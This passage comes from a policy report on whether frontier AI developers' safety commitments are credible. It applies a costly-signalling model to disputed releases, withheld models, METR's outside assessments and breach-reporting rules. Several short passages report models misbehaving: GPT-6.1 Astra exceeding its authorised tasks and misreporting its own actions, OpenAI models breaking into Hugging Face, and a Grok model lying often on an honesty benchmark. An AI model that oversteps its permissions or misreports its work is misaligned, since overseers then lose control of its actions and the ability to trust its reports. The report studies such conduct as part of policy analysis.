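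Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse. Hashim, though critical, says "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. Mowshowitz points out that the government had already informally forced a decision on one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, and argues that a formal power to take a model down first and argue afterwards would be better. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked in June for blocking power only "in a narrow way", so the draft was not a complete reversal.

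Hashim's most serious charge is that the bill could forestall stronger regulation. In this report's economic models, a company can forestall a law only by restraining itself. A mild federal law could forestall stronger regulation more reliably than self-restraint, because it would satisfy some of the demand for action and override stricter state laws. Campaigners would then have to persuade Congress to act again, which is harder than reviving a bill in the California legislature.

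### Backing a practice while opposing a bill

A company may willingly follow a practice and still have good reasons to oppose a bill that requires it. The company can quickly change its own policy if a test turns out to be useless, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. A bill can also combine a practice that nobody disputes with liability for other people's actions, as Meta feared SB 1047 would.

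How a company responds when legislators meet its objections helps to distinguish these motives. Anthropic named the parts of SB 1047 it disliked and gave the bill qualified support after legislators changed some of them. OpenAI's demand for a federal law was harder to meet, because Congress was not close to passing one in 2024. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint is some evidence that it sincerely wanted a federal law, and support for the FRONTIER Act would be better evidence.

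Developers have most readily accepted rules that let them write their own standards, like SB 53 and the September accord. They have resisted rules that would let someone else judge their precautions or stop a model. This pattern fits the threat explanation, since the power to stop a model could hurt a developer more than any reporting duty. It also fits the innocent reading, since a regulator's mistake in using these powers would do the most damage.

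## Which actions have shown that a commitment is credible

A pledge is easy to sign, so legislators and the public need other evidence that a company means it. Economists look for costly signals, which are actions that a sincere company would take but an insincere one would find too burdensome. The burden has to be heavier for the insincere company, because even a very burdensome action can't distinguish the two if it burdens them equally.

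### An invented example

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to any AI developer, because legislators then see less need for a law. The burden of letting outsiders inspect its safety work is 6 for a sincere developer, mostly in staff time and lost secrecy. It is 14 for an insincere one, which must also do the work it had planned to skip. The sincere developer would gain 4 from an inspection and the insincere one would lose 4, so only the sincere one agrees to it, and an observer can tell them apart. The burden of publishing a safety policy is 1 for either developer. Both gain 9 by publishing, so both publish, and the observer can't tell from this which one is sincere.

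Now suppose lawmakers are threatening to pass a strict law, and being believed would help prevent it. This raises the value of being believed to 15, so the insincere developer gains 1 from an inspection and also agrees to it. If the bill fails, the value falls back to 10 and the developer stops allowing inspections. A promise a company makes under threat is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than one it keeps after the threat has faded. This fits Short and Toffel's study of American factories, described earlier, in which facilities that committed under an explicit threat were less likely to follow through.

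Observers limit this effect if they know that insincere developers may copy the action, because they will then not fully believe anyone who takes it. Suppose half of all developers are sincere, and the value of acting falls in proportion to observers' doubts. At a value of 15, only about one insincere developer in 14 would copy the action, because any more copying would push its value below the cost of 14. The value would have to reach 28 before all of them copied it. A mild threat therefore weakens the signal only slightly, but a severe one can make the action useless as evidence of sincerity.

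Competition can make a sincere developer look insincere. If a rival is close behind, even a sincere developer might lose more from an inspection or a delay than it gains from being believed, and so refuse both. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard their voluntary safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced returns, whatever the developer's original motives.

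### A security rule narrowed eight days before it applied

Anthropic exempted "sophisticated insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. This group includes employees with access to systems that process the model weights.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It argued that theft was not a large part of the danger from a model that could help novices make weapons. It also argued that the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job did not depend on theft. Critics replied that thieves might want the weights for other reasons and then let them spread, and that criminals often break into companies through employees' accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exemption covered.

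The critics also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard. This is possible, but it could have been meeting the standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to continue. A developer may also understand a risk better as it gets closer, so a late revision can be honest. Still, the timing gave outsiders almost no chance to object before the release.

Regulatory pressure in the United States was fairly low. SB 1047 had failed, SB 53 was not yet law, and the House was about to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic still applied the rest of the ASL-3 protections, including its labour-intensive filters against chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to require them. No American law would have punished it for doing less, so in the terms of the example this is fairly good evidence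 of sincerity. The exemption is evidence that Anthropic would also make a promise easier to keep when it fell due.

### Three disputed releases

Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, has accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of breaking their own rules. It is a critic of all three companies and reports their defences secondhand.

xAI's rule was the easiest to check. Its August 2025 policy barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that coding models often act as agents, so losing control of a dishonest one is arguably a greater danger. xAI could also have written an exemption for coding models into the policy it had just published.

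Regulatory pressure was rising at the time, as the Senate had rejected the moratorium in July and SB 53 was before the California legislature. A company trying hard to look trustworthy would have had reason to delay the model, or at least to explain the exemption beforehand. xAI evidently valued an immediate release more than being believed on this point. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, one percentage point inside the limit. The limit may have made that model more honest, or xAI may have stopped improving its honesty once the model passed. In June 2026, the company removed the numerical limit.

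OpenAI's dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher interprets the Preparedness Framework to mean that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. Later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

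OpenAI's defence was that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI described its intentions accurately, a company that cannot measure an ability, and assumes that its models lack it, may never have to apply the safeguard. Anthropic, by contrast, applied the relevant safeguards in May 2025 when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

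Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

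A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean people used that model for a week before Google announced it. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Google may also have kept its promise, since the rule as Gallagher quotes it is about running evaluations, and a high score on reasoning puzzles does not establish that a model has become more dangerous. But outsiders could not check whether Google had kept it, and Google's account changed when the Midas Project pressed the company.

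Both releases came after SB 53 took effect, so a company could already be fined for breaking its published framework. The threat of a stricter federal law was weak. On 20 March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. OpenAI and Google each interpreted their own rule once a model was ready, and no independent body could settle a dispute over that interpretation before the release. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a company honestly disagreed about the wording or was making an excuse.

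### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

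OpenAI probably gave up a good deal by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. However, OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

OpenAI justified the decision by citing its own "bar" for safety and did not publicly tie it to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety before a release than that it will keep its written promises. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI will hold the next one to the same standard.

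Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But he objects to a private company deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. A company that withholds one model can release the next, and nobody outside has the authority to stop it.

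Withholding the model is a credible costly signal only if an insincere company would have released it, and such a company might well have withheld it too. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under heavy regulatory pressure. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, California was investigating the company, and the FRONTIER Act was before Congress. The White House accord came a day after OpenAI confirmed the decision, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Releasing a model that had failed such tests could have been very damaging.

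The contrast with GPT-5.3-Codex fits the example. OpenAI relied on a disputed interpretation to release that model in February, when a stricter law looked less likely, but stopped in September, when pressure was much greater. However, the two models failed in different ways, and two decisions are too few to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of bad test results. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, described earlier, also came at a time of high pressure, so neither company's restraint has yet been tested when pressure was low.

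### What outside assessors could see

An outside assessment could be a good signal, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it. The strength of the signal depends on what the assessors can see and who controls what they publish. Most of the record of such assessments comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which began publicly with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

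METR has both supported and criticised Anthropic's risk reporting. In March 2026, after seeing an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) criticised the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what its models could do, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had emerged since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

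METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response to its review, so the review had some effect. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. It relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not consider whether withholding that evidence was appropriate. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when redactions prevent readers from judging a report about a highly capable model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. On a literal reading, leaving evidence out of a report is not a redaction, so it would not trigger the first condition.

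The terms of access have varied too. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days to test it and received scores on 212 benchmarks, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a company with a veto can prevent the public from seeing an unfavourable review.

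METR did its largest assessment on better terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

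METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark data gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

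METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing methods that speed up research could accelerate the race it says it wants to slow. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell whether it was the real one.

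Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the withdrawal. The check would have been a particularly useful signal, because a company can't use the same computing power for both safety and competing. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

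Despite these limits, the assessment revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public report had left out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

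METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR the documents that made this criticism possible and did not prevent its publication. This is among the stronger signals of credibility in the record, because a company determined to mislead the public would have had good reason to refuse METR access.

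Regulatory pressure may partly explain why Anthropic gave METR this access, which began a few weeks after legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make outside evaluation compulsory. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links METR's "employee-like access" to the White House accord and to a promise the company had made in September. But METR had started work seven weeks before the accord, and Anthropic had been sharing unredacted reports since 2025, when no American law required it. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The evidence that its commitment is credible will be much stronger if it continues to give outsiders this much access after the threat of a law has faded.

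### Reports of breaches from inside the company

Employees can see breaches that outside assessors miss. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to any of several recipients, at least one of whom does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. If the report is about that officer, one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. A revision it released internally in February 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

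If an investigation confirms a breach that materially affects safety, Anthropic must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore cannot take a long silence as proof that the company has kept its promises. Anthropic did publish several minor lapses in October 2024, including the late tests. This is some evidence of candour, but Anthropic judged that all of them posed minimal risk, so it had little to lose by admitting them. Disclosing a serious breach during a profitable release would be harder. California protects employees who go to the attorney general, which gives them a reporting route that Anthropic does not control.

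The policy also makes deception harder by requiring Anthropic to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. The more people know that a public report is misleading, the more likely one of them is to object. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were safe, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish it.

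### Declaring that a threshold has been met

According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic had the same internal data and could have reached the conclusion on its own.

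An admission of this kind would have been a strong signal under the old policy, because it could have forced a pause. Its consequences are now much milder. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan for this threshold is ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review. The company had launched the security research by April and reached its goal for attacking its own safeguards in October. The admission might even attract investors, who could take faster research as good news. But it also carries some legal risk, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

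It is also unclear which duties the declaration triggers. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and the company relied on its expectation. But the automatic duty to obtain an outside review applies only to heavily redacted reports covering a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the declaration and this statement can both be true. Anthropic could then acknowledge the threshold while having no released model to which the automatic duty applies. Whether it obtains a full outside review of its next heavily redacted report will be a better test than the declaration.

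In the table below, a signal counts as tested if keeping to it has become expensive for at least one company and outsiders could see what that company did.

| Signal | Cost to the company | How easily it can reverse the action | Can outsiders check it? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | | | | |
| Publishing a safety policy | Low at first, higher as models improve | Easily, by revising the text | The text, but little of the practice | Disputes over OpenAI's and Google's compliance |
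| A numerical limit on release | High when a model fails | Easily, by deleting the number | Yes, if the benchmark is public | xAI released a model above its limit, then dropped the limit |
| Applying safeguards as a precaution | High | Fairly easily | Partly | Anthropic did so in May 2025 under low pressure, after narrowing one requirement |
| Withholding a finished model | High, but lower if the model is also a poor product | Easily, by releasing it later | The decision, but not the full test results | OpenAI did so in September 2026 under high pressure |
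| Giving assessors internal data | Higher for a company with something to hide | It can end access, but not retract published findings | Partly, because of redactions | METR published criticism, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| **Not yet tested** | | | | |
| Declaring a threshold met | Low since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | With difficulty, once in a prospectus | Not without internal data | Declared in November 2026, with unclear consequences |
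| Compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Moderate | By revising the policy | Yes, if the reviewer publishes | Anthropic has not said that any released model triggers it |
| Delaying a model when clearly ahead of competitors | Potentially very high | By revising the policy | Hardly, because it depends on rivals' unfinished models | No known case |
| Internal reports of breaches | Low until a serious breach occurs | By revising the policy | No, unless Anthropic or an employee goes public | No serious breach made public through this process |
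| External auditors under the White House accord | Unknown until the companies agree the terms | Easily, since there is no penalty | Unclear | Companies are due to hire them by the end of 2026 |
| Supporting a strict law that then passes | High, and shared with competitors | With great difficulty | Yes | No federal law of this kind yet |
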